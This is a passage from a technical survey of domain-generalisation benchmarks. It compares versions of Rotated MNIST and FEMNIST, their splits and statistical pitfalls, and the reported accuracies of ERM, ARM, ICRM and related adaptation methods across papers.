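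Later papers usually cite the version from Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues (2015), in *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders*. They picked 1,000 MNIST digits, 100 of each class, shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels and made six copies of the set, rotated counterclockwise by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. They trained on five angles, tested on the sixth, and repeated this for each angle. The matching copies suited their method, which learns to redraw a digit seen at one angle as it would look at the others.

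The drawback is that the same 1,000 digit images appear in training and test. A classifier tested at 30 degrees was trained on every test image at 15 and 45 degrees. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider this a leak of test data. For DomainBed, they kept the six angles but divided all 70,000 MNIST images among them, so each image occurs at only one angle.

Zhang and colleagues took the test digits for their ARM version of Rotated MNIST from MNIST's test set, so no test image appears in training at any angle.

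| | Ghifary and colleagues | DomainBed | ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles | 0 to 75 degrees in steps of 15 | 0 to 75 degrees in steps of 15 | 0 to 130 degrees in steps of 10 |
| Images | 1,000 per angle | 70,000, or about 11,667 per angle | 32,292 for training; 3,000 per angle for each test |
| Do the same digits recur at several angles? | Yes, all of them | No | Yes in the test set, but training and test digits are separate |
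| Is the test angle new? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score | Average over the six angles | Average over the six angles | Average and worst of the 14 angles |

Even papers that use the same six angles can differ in the amount of data. *Best sources forward* (2018) used 1,000 images per class, ten times as many as Ghifary and colleagues, while *Learning to Learn with Variational Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2020) went back to 100. In their list of earlier results, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rank the 92.0% from *Best sources forward* with Ghifary and colleagues' 87.6%, but the extra images probably explain some of the apparent progress.

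Some other papers keep DomainBed's images but change the test. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) always tests on 0 degrees and trains on the other five angles. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) does the reverse, using labels only at 0 degrees and treating each of the other angles as a target. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge* (2022) changes the images too. It uses 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, turns the images clockwise and keeps only the digits 1, 2 and 3.

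Some datasets with the same name do not test a shift to new angles. In *Implicit Equivariance in Convolutional Networks* (2021), every image has a random angle from the full circle. In *Rotational Rectification Network* (2017), the task is to estimate the angle, not to name the digit. *RotatedMNIST* in the software library CapyMOA presents rotations as a series of tasks, to study how a model learns new tasks over time. Continuum's *DomainBed* page has a similar example with four of DomainBed's angles. According to the page, the example uses the same angles for training and testing, unlike the original.

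### Angles between and beyond the training angles

When DomainBed leaves out 30 degrees, the training data include digits at 15 and 45 degrees, so the classifier can interpolate. When it leaves out 0 or 75 degrees, all the training angles are on one side of the missing angle, so the classifier has to extrapolate. Extrapolation is harder, even though the nearest training angle is 15 degrees away in both cases.

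| Accuracy on the left-out angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on raw pixels (Ghifary and colleagues) | 52.4 | 74.1 | 71.4 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 55.4 | 63.7 |
| D-MTAE, the best method of Ghifary and colleagues | 82.5 | 96.3 | 93.4 | 78.6 | 94.2 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
| DIVA, the best earlier result in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's list | 93.5 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 93.0 | 97.2 |
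| ERM in DomainBed | 95.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 96.7 | 98.0 |

In DomainBed, ERM misclassifies about 1% of the digits at the four inner angles, but 4.4% at 0 degrees and 3.3% at 75. Variation in handwriting may be part of the reason. Ghifary and colleagues note that the original digits are not all perfectly upright, so a slanted digit turned by 15 degrees may look much like an upright one turned by 30. Digits at an inner angle can overlap in this way with those at the angles on either side, but 0 and 75 degrees each have only one neighbouring angle.

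Averaging the six tests hides this difference, because four of them only require interpolating between training angles. ERM beats DIVA by 0.8 points on average because it does better at the two outer angles, while DIVA is slightly better at the other four. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used far more images than the usual version provides, and they list this among the likely reasons for ERM's high score.

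The low scores at 45 degrees in the first two rows have a different cause, more likely the small, low-resolution dataset or the weaker models than the geometry of the digits. Ghifary and colleagues thought the geometry was responsible, because every model they tested did badly at that angle, mostly on the digits 4, 6 and 9. But ERM scores highest at 45 degrees in DomainBed, so a 45-degree turn does not make these digits unrecognisable.

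Even DomainBed's hardest cases test only 15 degrees beyond the training range, so they provide no evidence about how a classifier trained on digits rotated by up to 75 degrees would perform on one rotated by 130. The ARM version tests at 130 degrees, but its training data also includes that angle.

### Rare angles in the ARM version

Zhang and colleagues made the larger angles progressively rarer in training.

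| Angles | Training images at each angle | Share of all training images | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 and 20 degrees | 7,560 | 70.2% | 21.4% |
| 30, 40 and 50 degrees | 2,160 | 20.1% | 21.4% |
| 60, 70 and 80 degrees | 648 | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| 90, 100 and 110 degrees | 324 | 3.0% | 21.4% |
| 120 and 130 degrees | 108 | 0.7% | 14.3% |

The total is

$$3(7560+2160+648+324)+2(108)=32{,}292 .$$

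Half of the test images are rotated by 70 degrees or more, compared with 7.7% of the training images. At 130 degrees, the training set has about 11 examples of each digit.

ERM's accuracy averages 93.6% across angles but falls to 74.3% at its worst angle, presumably one of the two rarest. Since all angles count equally, that one angle accounts for more than a quarter of the errors. Sampling every angle equally often during training raises accuracy at the worst angle to 80.2%, so part of the problem is how little weight ERM gives to rare angles. But equal sampling repeats the same 108 images many times, and cannot supply the variety of handwriting in 7,560 images.

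Zhang and colleagues describe the training and test groups in this subpopulation shift as "semantically the same", but Gupta and colleagues report results on it as "OOD test accuracy", next to results for new hospitals and new writers. The label is defensible if "OOD" is read broadly, because the proportions of the angles change between training and test. But the classifier has seen the test angles during training, so a high score is no evidence that a method can handle new ones, although a reader could easily take the label to mean that.

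The worst-angle score is also sensitive to chance. Zhang and colleagues choose the checkpoint with the best worst-angle accuracy on validation data, estimated from 300 images per angle. At 80% accuracy, the estimate for each angle has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so chance can affect which checkpoint they report. The final test uses 3,000 images per angle, which reduces the standard error to about 0.7 points.

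### Too easy, and too easy to solve by other means

The DomainBed version leaves almost no room for improvement. With model selection on held-out data from the training angles, all nine methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested scored between 97.9% and 98.1%. If ERM did as well at 0 and 75 degrees as it does at the angles between them, its average would rise by only about one point. Rotated MNIST adds about 14 points to every method's average across DomainBed's seven datasets and barely affects how the methods rank.

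The ARM version leaves more room for improvement, at least at its worst angle, but it shares another weakness, which is that the shift is a single transformation known in advance. Rotating the 7,560 upright training digits by 130 degrees would give the rarest angle as many examples as the most common one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat augmentation with rotations as "off-limits" on this dataset, although they allow augmentation based on prior knowledge for natural shifts. The rule is sensible, but it excludes the first thing a practitioner with this problem would try.

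The line is harder to draw when knowledge of rotation is built into the network or the training task. For example, a rotation-equivariant network has internal features that change predictably when the image turns. It may do well on Rotated MNIST without doing any better on images from a new hospital or camera.

Test-time training (TTT), one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with ARM, adapts a network by having it predict the rotation of images. Its worst-angle accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 74.3% for ERM and 75.1% for batch-normalisation adaptation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training a network to predict rotation may make it more robust to rotation specifically, which is plausible but not established by the scores alone. TTT improved accuracy even more in the worst environment of CIFAR-10-C, where the shift is not a rotation, and hardly at all on Tiny-ImageNet-C.

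### When a 6 becomes a 9

Rotation can also remove the information that identifies a digit. A 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a classifier that ignored orientation would confuse the two. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether any features identify every digit and are unaffected by rotation. For 6 and 9, the only such features are small differences in how people write them.

The risk of confusing a rotated 6 with a 9 depends on the version. Angles in the DomainBed version differ by at most 75 degrees, too little to turn one into the other. In the ARM version they differ by up to 130 degrees, still 50 short of a half-turn, though untidy handwriting can make up some of the difference. FedLab's *rotated_mnist*, written for research on training across many separate devices, uses 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees by default, so nearly the same image can be a 6 in one environment and a 9 in another.

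Rotation can make digits ambiguous, which is a reason to test adaptive methods on rotated digits. Gupta and colleagues point out that other unlabelled images from the same environment can help distinguish digits that look alike because of their rotation. If the other digits are all steeply tilted, an apparent 9 may well be a 6. The relation between image and label then depends on the angle, so the shift is partly a concept shift. A method that removes all information about the angle would also remove information that helps distinguish these digits.

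### Why researchers still use it

Rotated MNIST takes little compute because its images are small and grayscale, and DomainBed uses a small network for them instead of the ResNet-50 it uses for photographs.

Rotated MNIST also avoids a problem with Camelyon17, where the test data may simply be harder to classify. In the ARM version, the test digits at 130 degrees come from the same set as those at 0 degrees, and rotating an image destroys very little detail. Apart from the ambiguous cases, a drop in accuracy at 130 degrees must therefore come mainly from the shortage of training examples at that angle.

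Rotated MNIST is useful for finding faults in methods because almost all of them do well on it. In DomainBed, the domain-invariant method DANN scored 97.9% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models on held-out data from the training angles. When they selected models by leaving out each training angle in turn, its accuracy fell to 89.1%. At 15 degrees it averaged 78.1% over three repetitions, with a standard error of 16.5 points, so at least one repetition failed badly. ERM scored 98.0% under both procedures. On a harder dataset, a failure like DANN's could be mistaken for the difficulty of the task, but here it clearly points to a problem with the method or its settings.

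Researchers can also add a second shift whose effect they know. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) introduces Rotated-Colored MNIST, which combines rotation with colours that act as a shortcut to the label. With this dataset, researchers can make the training environments more varied without increasing the total amount of training, which would be difficult with hospitals or cameras. The paper uses the dataset to study how its method behaves, and also tests the method on DomainBed and on iWildCam's photographs.

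## What does FEMNIST test?

FEMNIST (Federated Extended MNIST) tests whether a classifier can read the handwriting of people who are not in its training data. Like Rotated MNIST, it consists of small greyscale images of single characters, but it includes letters as well as digits, and each environment is one person's handwriting instead of an artificial rotation.

### From paper forms to a federated benchmark

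The images come from Special Database 19, which the US standards institute NIST first published in 1995 for research on machine reading. About 3,600 people, including Census employees and high-school students, filled in forms with separate fields for digits, capitals and lowercase letters. NIST cut the forms into about 810,000 images of single characters and checked the labels by hand.

Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) converted these images to MNIST's 28-by-28-pixel format to create *EMNIST*. It has 814,255 characters in 62 classes (ten digits, 26 capitals and 26 small letters), and almost half of the characters are digits. They split the characters randomly between training and test sets, so most writers probably appear in both. EMNIST itself therefore does not test a shift between writers.

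Caldas, Duddu and colleagues (2018) created FEMNIST by grouping the characters by writer. It is part of *LEAF*, a collection of datasets for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Each FEMNIST writer stands for one device, or "client". The dataset has 805,263 images from 3,550 writers, an average of 227 per writer with a standard deviation of 89.

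The version used in domain generalisation is much smaller. Zhang and colleagues took about a tenth of the writers, left out anyone with fewer than 100 images, and put each remaining writer in only one part of the data.

| Part | Writers | Images | Average per writer | Smallest writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 262 | 62,732 | 239 | 104 |
| Validation | 50 | 8,484 | 170 | 119 |
| Test | 35 | 8,439 | 241 | 140 |

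Zhang and colleagues say the writers were assigned at random, but the validation writers have on average about 70 fewer images each than the others. Given how much the number of images per writer varies in LEAF, the average for 50 randomly chosen writers would typically differ from the overall average by about 13 images, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The validation writers may also differ in other ways, which matters because Zhang and colleagues use them to choose which checkpoint to report.

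Other versions have the same or a similar name. The one in TensorFlow's *tff.simulation.datasets.emnist.load_data* has 3,400 writers and 749,068 images. Flower Labs' *femnist* has about 814,000 images, roughly 9,000 more than LEAF reports. According to its *Dataset Card for FEMNIST*, users have to make their own test split.

EMNIST and FEMNIST images can also look different. EMNIST enlarges each character to fill the frame. According to TensorFlow, its version of FEMNIST, which is based on LEAF's, does not standardise the characters' size or centre them. That version also shows dark characters on a light background, the reverse of the usual MNIST format. A network trained on one dataset and tested on the other could therefore face an unintended shift, although Zhang and colleagues call them "the same dataset".

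### Familiar writers and new ones

Many federated learning studies test on the same people they trained on. *RegionFed* (2026), for example, trains on 90% of the characters from each of 200 writers and tests on the other 10%. TensorFlow's version also splits each writer's images between training and test. This makes sense if a model will serve the people whose devices helped train it, but it does not show how well the model reads handwriting from people outside the training data.

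Tests on new writers also differ in what data the model gets from each writer. Caldas and colleagues used new writers in their FEMNIST experiment, but one of their two methods, Reptile, trained further on labelled characters from each test writer. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive methods receive only unlabelled images. A new user could provide those just by writing, but would have to identify each character to provide labels.

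Like Tiny-ImageNet-C, the ARM version of FEMNIST has no in-distribution score, so it cannot show how much accuracy a model loses because the writers are new. ERM averages 79.1% on the test writers in the published paper, but many of its errors would probably occur with familiar writers too. Cohen and colleagues cite a group of seven deep networks that reached only 88.1% on the 62 classes, despite training on far more NIST images.

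### What changes from one writer to the next

The most obvious difference is style. People slant their letters differently, press harder or use different shapes, so images of the same character vary.

The mix of characters also varies between writers. An average writer contributes 227 images, with about 11 of each digit but only about two of each capital and each lowercase letter, so some letters are likely to be missing. A method that adapts to a writer's images may therefore respond to an unusual mix of characters instead of an unusual style.

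The third difference between writers is which character they mean by a given shape. Zhang and colleagues' ambiguous character could be a "2" with a loop or a two-storey "a", the form common in print. The writer's other 2s have no loop and their other a's have two storeys, so this one is probably an "a".

Capital and small "o" are harder to tell apart because they have the same shape and differ mainly in size. EMNIST removes the size difference by enlarging both to fill the frame. Even in versions that keep the original size, a single image is not enough, since one person's small "o" can be as big as another's capital. The rest of the word would usually show which one it is, but FEMNIST presents each character on its own.

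The best possible accuracy on an image $x$, for a classifier that sees nothing else, is

$$\max_y p(y\mid x).$$

Suppose that 60% of handwritten circles of a certain size are capital O's and 40% are small o's. No classifier can get more than 60% of them right from the image alone, however much data it trains on. If the classifier is also given the writer's identity $e$, the limit becomes $\max_y p(y\mid x,e)$, which could be close to 100% for somebody whose capital O's are always much larger than their small ones.

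Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this. If $H$ is the average uncertainty about the label, the most that knowing the environment can remove is

$$H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,E)=I(Y;E\mid X).$$

The right-hand side is the information that the writer's identity adds once the image is known. Under the theorem's assumptions, an adaptive model gains all of this information when it sees unlimited unlabelled images from a training environment. FEMNIST's test writers did not appear in training and have a few hundred images each, so the theorem explains why adaptation could help but does not guarantee that it will.

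A model should still make some errors on FEMNIST even when it has all of a writer's images. Zhang and colleagues state that, in each of their test problems, an expert could label the inputs from an environment after seeing only unlabelled inputs from it. This is doubtful for FEMNIST. Cohen and colleagues checked some of the original forms and concluded that confusion between capitals and small letters came from inconsistent handwriting, not from wrong labels. If someone writes capital and small "o" at the same size, seeing more unlabelled examples will not help tell them apart.

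Such confusions are common enough to affect the scores. NIST suggests merging the capital and small forms of 15 letters, including C, O, S and X, which leaves 47 classes. This raised the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' network from 77.6% to 80.9%. It raised that of the seven deep networks from 88.1% to 91.8%, removing nearly a third of their errors. Reporting accuracy on 47 classes alongside the usual 62 would show whether a method handles new handwriting better or is only better at guessing the case of a letter.

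### The worst of 35 writers

Even if the model were equally likely to recognize any writer's characters correctly, the worst writer's score would fall below the average by chance, as with the Amazon reviewers in WILDS.

Suppose the model's true accuracy is 80% for all 35 test writers and each has 241 images. The standard error of one writer's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{241}}\approx 2.58\text{ points}.$$

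The lowest of 35 values from a normal distribution is on average 2.11 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected worst score is

$$80-2.11\times2.58\approx74.6\%.$$

In nine out of ten such tests, the worst score would be between roughly 72% and 76%. So a worst-writer accuracy of 75% with an average of 80% is no evidence that any writer's handwriting is harder for the model to classify than the others'.

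The real gap is much larger. In the published paper, ERM scores 62.4% on its worst writer, 16.7 points below its average. If accuracy follows a bell curve across writers, a gap of this size implies a standard deviation of about $16.7/2.11\approx7.9$ points between their scores. Removing the part due to chance leaves

$$\sqrt{7.9^2-2.6^2}\approx7.5\text{ points}.$$

Most of the variation between writers is therefore real, and chance probably lowers the worst score by only about two points. Subtracting the example's 5.4 points would overcorrect, because the example assumed that all writers were equally easy to read. The two-point estimate is rough, since one very unusual writer could produce the same gap.

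Zhang and colleagues give a standard error of 0.4 points for ERM's worst-writer accuracy, but this covers only variation between training runs. Replacing one of the 35 writers could change the score much more.

The lowest score also depends on how many writers are in the test. With 3,550 equally readable writers instead of 35, chance alone would put the lowest score near 71%. Caldas and colleagues recommend reporting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles across clients. The 10th percentile depends much less on a single person and does not keep falling as a test adds writers.

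### How different are the writers?

Federated-learning researchers disagree about whether FEMNIST's writers differ enough to make a demanding test. In *Federated Dataset Simulation*, Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) compared the division by writer with an artificial division into the same number of clients, which uses a pretrained network to group images that look alike. They measured how much the mix of labels differs between clients (Jensen–Shannon divergence), how much the images differ (maximum mean discrepancy), and how often an image's nearest neighbours belong to the same client.

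| Measure | Divided by writer | Artificial division | Expected if all writers were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in labels | 0.130 | 0.643 | About 0.07 |
| Difference in images | 0.043 | 0.465 | – |
| Nearest neighbours from the same client | 12.7% | 65.4% | About 0.03% |

By all three measures, real writers differ much less than the artificial clients. The difference in labels is even smaller than it looks. Two people drawing $n$ characters each from the same mix of $K$ classes would still end up with different proportions, and their expected divergence is approximately

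$$\frac{K-1}{8}\cdot\frac{2}{n}=\frac{61}{8}\cdot\frac{2}{227}\approx0.07.$$

Chance could therefore account for about half of the measured 0.130. The same formula gives values close to those Siomos and colleagues report for random divisions of Tiny ImageNet.

The nearest-neighbour result, however, suggests that handwriting does have individual style. If it had none, only about 0.03% of an image's neighbours would come from the same writer, given 3,550 writers, so 12.7% is roughly 400 times the share expected by chance. Both estimates assume that Siomos and colleagues used all of LEAF's writers and images. The artificial division scores higher because it is designed to group similar images, and Siomos and colleagues acknowledge that larger differences do not by themselves make a benchmark more realistic.

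Individual style may still matter little when a model trains on many people. *Asking the Crowd the Right Question* (2026) trains a simple digit classifier on ten real writers, weighted so that their quirks partly cancel out. Compared with equal weights, this cuts the excess risk (the loss above the best achievable for the average writer) by about 10%. The gain fades as the number of writers grows, presumably because their quirks then cancel out even with equal weights. With 262 training writers, this weighting may help little, though the experiment covers only digits and average performance.

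*Robust Multi-Task Learning for Principal Component Analysis* (2026) provides evidence of larger differences. It analyses the main patterns of variation in images from 25 writers, treating each writer as a separate task. Methods that pooled the writers' data without allowing for their differences suffered from negative transfer, meaning that data from some writers worsened the results for others. The paper suggests that a few outlying writers may drive the results. The 25 writers have 308 to 436 images each, well above the FEMNIST average of 227, so they may not be typical.

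These findings are compatible if most people write fairly similarly and a few write differently. A model trained on many writers' combined data would then do well on average but badly on those few. The gap between ERM's average and worst scores also suggests this.

The differences between FEMNIST's writers may not resemble those between real devices. *Towards Personalized Federated Learning* (2021), a survey, argues that LEAF does not fully reflect the variety of federated data because it reuses existing public datasets. All of FEMNIST's writers filled in similar forms, which probably makes their mixes of characters more alike than those of people writing on their own phones. *Decentralized Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) uses an extra file to "further increase the heterogeneity" of the dataset. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, prefers natural divisions to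 artificial ones, but recommends that researchers measure and report how much the clients differ.

The same images could provide a harder test if models were trained on the Census employees' digits and tested on the students', or the reverse. The population of writers would then change as well as the individuals. NIST originally suggested using the students' digits only for testing because they were harder to read than the employees'. Cohen and colleagues mixed the two groups, partly out of concern that they might be too different, but that difference would be useful for studying distribution shift. Separating the groups is easier with Flower Labs' release, which records which part of the original collection each character came from.

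## Are methods compared on equal terms?

Methods are often not compared on equal terms. ERM labels each test image on its own, while adaptive methods such as ARM also use other images from the same environment. Papers also train and tune their baselines differently, and two papers report ERM scores ten points apart on Tiny-ImageNet-C. Results can also change with the validation data that researchers use to choose their settings.

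### What each method sees at test time

ARM's training objective counts errors only after the model has adapted to a batch of $K$ images:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),y_k\big)\right],\qquad \theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi).$$

Here $z$ is a training environment, $g$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, and $h$ is the adaptation step, which can have weights $\phi$ of its own. Zhang and colleagues tested three versions:

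- ARM-CML runs a second network over every image in the batch, averages the outputs, and gives the classifier this average along with each image.
- ARM-BN replaces the stored batch-normalisation statistics with those of the batch.
- ARM-LL takes one gradient step on a learned loss that needs no labels.

In-Context Risk Minimisation (ICRM), the method of *Context is Environment*, works with a growing sequence instead of a batch. It minimises

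$$\sum_{j=1}^{t}\ell\big(h(x_j;\,x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}),\,y_j\big)$$

over sequences of images from one environment, so only earlier images serve as context for image $x_j$. Here $h$ is a network that ends in a transformer, the architecture behind language models. It can draw on one particular earlier image, such as another looped "2", while ARM-CML has only an average. The first image in every sequence has no context, so ICRM's training also covers images on their own. ARM's training does not. That probably explains why Gupta and colleagues measured only 36.5% for ARM on Rotated MNIST without context, compared with 95.5% when it had 100 images.

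| Method | Uses environment labels in training? | Unlabelled test images it sees | What it does with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | Only the one it is labelling | – |
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | No | A batch | Recomputes the activation statistics |
| TENT | No | A batch | Takes ten gradient steps that make its predictions more confident |
| ARM | Yes | A batch | Adapts in the way it learned in training |
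| ICRM | Yes | Up to 100 earlier images | Uses them as context |

The adaptive methods also require information about which test images belong together. Benchmarks record the environment of every image, and the evaluation uses that record to form batches and sequences. On a personal phone this information is available without labeling, since most of the handwriting is the owner's. Elsewhere it may not be available, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that ICRM needs test images from one environment or from a slowly changing one.

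### How much the extra images help

The table gives the main results from the final version of the ARM paper, published at NeurIPS 2021. Each cell shows average accuracy, then accuracy in the worst environment. TTT is test-time training.

| Method | Rotated MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.6 / 74.5 | 79.1 / 62.4 | 70.4 / 54.1 | 41.9 / 20.3 |
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 94.4 / 78.0 | 80.0 / 65.7 | 70.9 / 60.6 | 42.8 / 26.5 |
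| TTT | 95.4 / 81.1 | 84.2 / 68.6 | 71.7 / 61.5 | 37.7 / 27.6 |
| ARM-CML | 96.3 / 88.0 | 86.4 / 70.9 | 70.3 / 61.2 | 43.3 / 29.1 |
| ARM-BN | 95.6 / 83.3 | 83.2 / 64.5 | 72.4 / 61.7 | 43.3 / 28.3 |
| ARM-LL | 96.9 / 88.9 | 84.3 / 67.0 | 72.5 / 61.2 | 35.7 / 25.4 |

The best score in every column comes from a version of ARM, but ARM has three entries and each other method has one. No single version is best in every column, and ARM-LL averages six points less than ERM on Tiny-ImageNet-C. The gains are clearest on handwriting. On the two sets of corrupted photographs, ARM's lead over the best other method is less than one point on average.

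Access to unlabelled test images does not explain all of ARM-CML's gain on Rotated MNIST. Zhang and colleagues also gave these images to DANN, a domain-invariant method, during training, which took 42 runs, three for each angle. DANN's worst-angle accuracy rose from 78.8% to 82.4%, still well below ARM-CML's 88.0%.

The same ICRM model can run with or without context, so its results show how much its accuracy depends on context. The cells again give average and worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, which has only one test hospital.

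| Benchmark | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 images | ICRM, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3 / 59.0 | 78.7 / 59.8 | 87.2 / 69.3 | 87.8 / 70.6 |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2 / 80.8 | 93.6 / 82.5 | 96.1 / 88.5 | 96.2 / 88.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 31.8 / 9.5 | 38.3 / 18.8 | 39.2 / 19.2 | 39.2 / 19.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 |

On FEMNIST and Rotated MNIST, ICRM without context is about as accurate on average as ERM, so nearly all of its advantage comes from the context images. Using 25 of them helps almost as much as using 100. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, 6.5 of the 7.4 points that ICRM gains over ERM remain without context, and on Camelyon17 context slightly lowers the score. Access to test data is therefore not the main reason ICRM and ERM differ on these last two benchmarks.

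Labels for the context images added little to ICRM's average accuracy on FEMNIST. Gupta and colleagues trained a version that also receives the labels, and with 100 context images it averaged 87.9%, against 87.8% without labels. Accuracy for the worst writer rose more, from 70.6% to 74.9%.

The best-controlled evidence in both papers comes from training the same model on mixed batches. The architecture and the access to test images stay the same, but the other images in each training batch or sequence come from all environments, so they carry no information about any particular one.

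| Benchmark | ARM-CML | ARM-CML, mixed training | ICRM | ICRM, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 96.3 / 88.0 | 90.1 / 63.5 | 96.2 / 88.8 | 92.7 / 76.6 |
| FEMNIST | 86.4 / 70.9 | 81.6 / 61.8 | 87.8 / 70.6 | 80.9 / 62.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 43.3 / 29.1 | 42.5 / 26.3 | 39.2 / 19.4 | 39.3 / 19.4 |
| Camelyon17 | – | – | 90.8 | 90.7 |

In both papers, learning to use the environment matters a great deal on rotated digits and handwriting, and little or not at all on corrupted photographs. This is plausible, because handwritten characters and rotated digits can be ambiguous on their own. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and other blurred images provide no information about its label, though they can help a network correct for the blur.

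Extra images can also hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues ran batch-normalisation adaptation and ARM-BN on five WILDS datasets. On iWildCam, adaptation alone cut macro F1 from 31.0 to 13.8, and ARM-BN cut it to 23.2. A likely reason is that cameras record different species, so a batch's statistics depend on the animals in it as well as on the camera. On RxRx1, adaptation alone lowered accuracy from 29.9% to 20.0%, while ARM-BN raised it to 31.2%. Both methods did worse than ERM in FMoW's worst region. At Camelyon17's test hospital, however, adaptation alone raised accuracy from 70.3% to 88.6%, slightly more than ARM-BN's 87.2%, so ARM's training added nothing there.

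### The same benchmark in two papers

Gupta and colleagues tested several of the ARM paper's methods on the same splits. Their version of ARM appears to be ARM-CML, since they describe using its context network. Their figures for the adaptive methods below are for 100 images.

| Method | Source | Rotated MNIST | FEMNIST | Tiny-ImageNet-C | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Zhang and colleagues | 93.6 / 74.5 | 79.1 / 62.4 | 41.9 / 20.3 | 70.3 |
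| ERM | Gupta and colleagues | 94.2 / 80.8 | 79.3 / 59.0 | 31.8 / 9.5 | 68.6 |
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | Zhang and colleagues | 94.4 / 78.0 | 80.0 / 65.7 | 42.8 / 26.5 | 88.6 |
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | Gupta and colleagues | 94.3 / 80.9 | 82.4 / 65.3 | 2.1 / 1.7 | 89.9 |
| ARM-CML | Zhang and colleagues | 96.3 / 88.0 | 86.4 / 70.9 | 43.3 / 29.1 | – |
| ARM-CML | Gupta and colleagues | 95.5 / 87.9 | 84.6 / 58.8 | 31.0 / 8.2 | 59.7 |
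| ICRM | Gupta and colleagues | 96.2 / 88.8 | 87.8 / 70.6 | 39.2 / 19.4 | 90.8 |

The two papers report fairly similar averages on FEMNIST, but their results for the worst writer support different conclusions. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, ICRM beats ARM by 11.8 points on the worst writer. That lead disappears when ICRM is compared with the score Zhang and colleagues obtained for ARM-CML. On Rotated MNIST, ICRM and ARM are about equal with either paper's figures.

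The main problem is with Tiny-ImageNet-C, where ICRM's best average, 39.2% with 100 images of context, is lower than the 41.9% that Zhang and colleagues got from ERM with no context. ICRM beat the baselines in its own paper, but those baselines were weak. Two of them, IB-ERM, which adds a penalty to ERM's loss, and Mixup, which trains on blends of images, scored higher than ERM, at 35.5% each. Without context, ICRM leads these two by 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 points over ERM.

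Both papers started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the basic network does not explain the ten-point difference in ERM's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained for 50 epochs by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, which they had chosen in preliminary experiments. Gupta and colleagues used the Adam optimiser and tried five random combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for each method. They also froze the batch-normalisation layers before training ICRM, so those layers kept the statistics of full-size, undamaged photographs. They do not say whether they did the same for the baselines, but they probably did, because they follow DomainBed's training protocol, which freezes these layers. Any of these choices could lower ERM's accuracy, and neither paper tests them separately.

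Frozen layers could also explain why accuracy with batch-normalisation adaptation fell to 2.1%, where guessing gets 0.5%. In ordinary training, these layers normalise each batch by its own statistics, so the network's other weights adjust to batch statistics. If the layers are frozen, the other weights adjust to the stored values instead, and replacing those values at test time changes every later activation in ways the network was not trained to handle. Batch size is not a plausible cause, because accuracy was 1.7% with 25 images and barely higher with 100, the number that Zhang and colleagues used.

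But freezing alone cannot explain why adaptation failed on Tiny-ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-R, where accuracy fell from 58.9% to 13.1% with 100 images. Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of network on Camelyon17, where adaptation worked very well, and on CIFAR-10-C, where it helped a little. Tiny-ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R both have 200 classes and store their images in one folder per class. If the test batches followed the order of the files, most images in a batch would show the same kind of object, and normalisation would remove much of what identifies it. This is speculation, and the example sequences in the paper do mix several classes. Rerunning the baselines with shuffled batches, and with the layers frozen and unfrozen, would show whether batch order or freezing caused the failures.

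Some of the published numbers are wrong. For TENT on Rotated MNIST with 25 images, Gupta and colleagues report 88.5% at the worst angle and 88.0% on average, but an average can't be lower than its smallest member. TENT and ICRM are both listed at 88.5% at the worst angle with 25 and with 50 images, so this looks like a copying error. Batch-normalisation adaptation, which behaves much like TENT on this dataset, scores 70.9% and 76.9% in those two settings. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, TENT's worst-group accuracy without context is 9.4% in the main results and 1.2% in the appendix. Neither mistake affects ICRM's own scores.

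Results also change when the same people repeat the work. Zhang and colleagues had released an earlier version of the ARM paper in February 2021, with the same splits. It gave ERM 41.4% on Tiny-ImageNet-C, close to the final 41.9%, but other scores moved much further:

| Result | February 2021 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ERM, average | 69.8 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, batch-normalisation adaptation, average | 79.4 | 70.9 |
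| FEMNIST, ARM-BN, worst writer | 72.6 | 64.5 |
| FEMNIST, ARM-CML, worst writer | 67.8 | 70.9 |
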